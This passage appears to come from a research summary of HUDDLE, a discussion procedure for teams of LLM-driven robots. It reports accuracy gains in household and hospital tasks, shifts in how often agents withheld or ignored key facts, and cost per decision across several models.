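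The last two methods use the same number of calls and similar numbers of tokens, so HUDDLE's advantage doesn't come from a larger budget. In the living room, HUDDLE took about nine rounds instead of ten and raised accuracy from 65% to 95% with Gemini and from 60% to 83% with Claude, though the agents wrote more in each round.

Agents can share the necessary facts and still decide wrongly if they overlook them. Among wrong decisions in a hospital task with misleading notes and conflicting records, the share in which a robot withheld a necessary fact fell from 89% to 34% with HUDDLE. But the share in which the team ignored a reported fact rose from 28% to 55%.

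Stronger models need less help from a procedure like HUDDLE. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon made almost no mistakes in the household tasks with open discussion. In a harder version of the hospital task, HUDDLE improved Astra's accuracy by 8 percentage points, which is only about one of the 12 cases, and Argon's by 17. A weaker model with a better procedure can also cost less. In the living room, GPT-5.6 luna with HUDDLE was right 93% of the time at about 3 cents per decision, while GPT-6 Astra was always right at about 86 cents.
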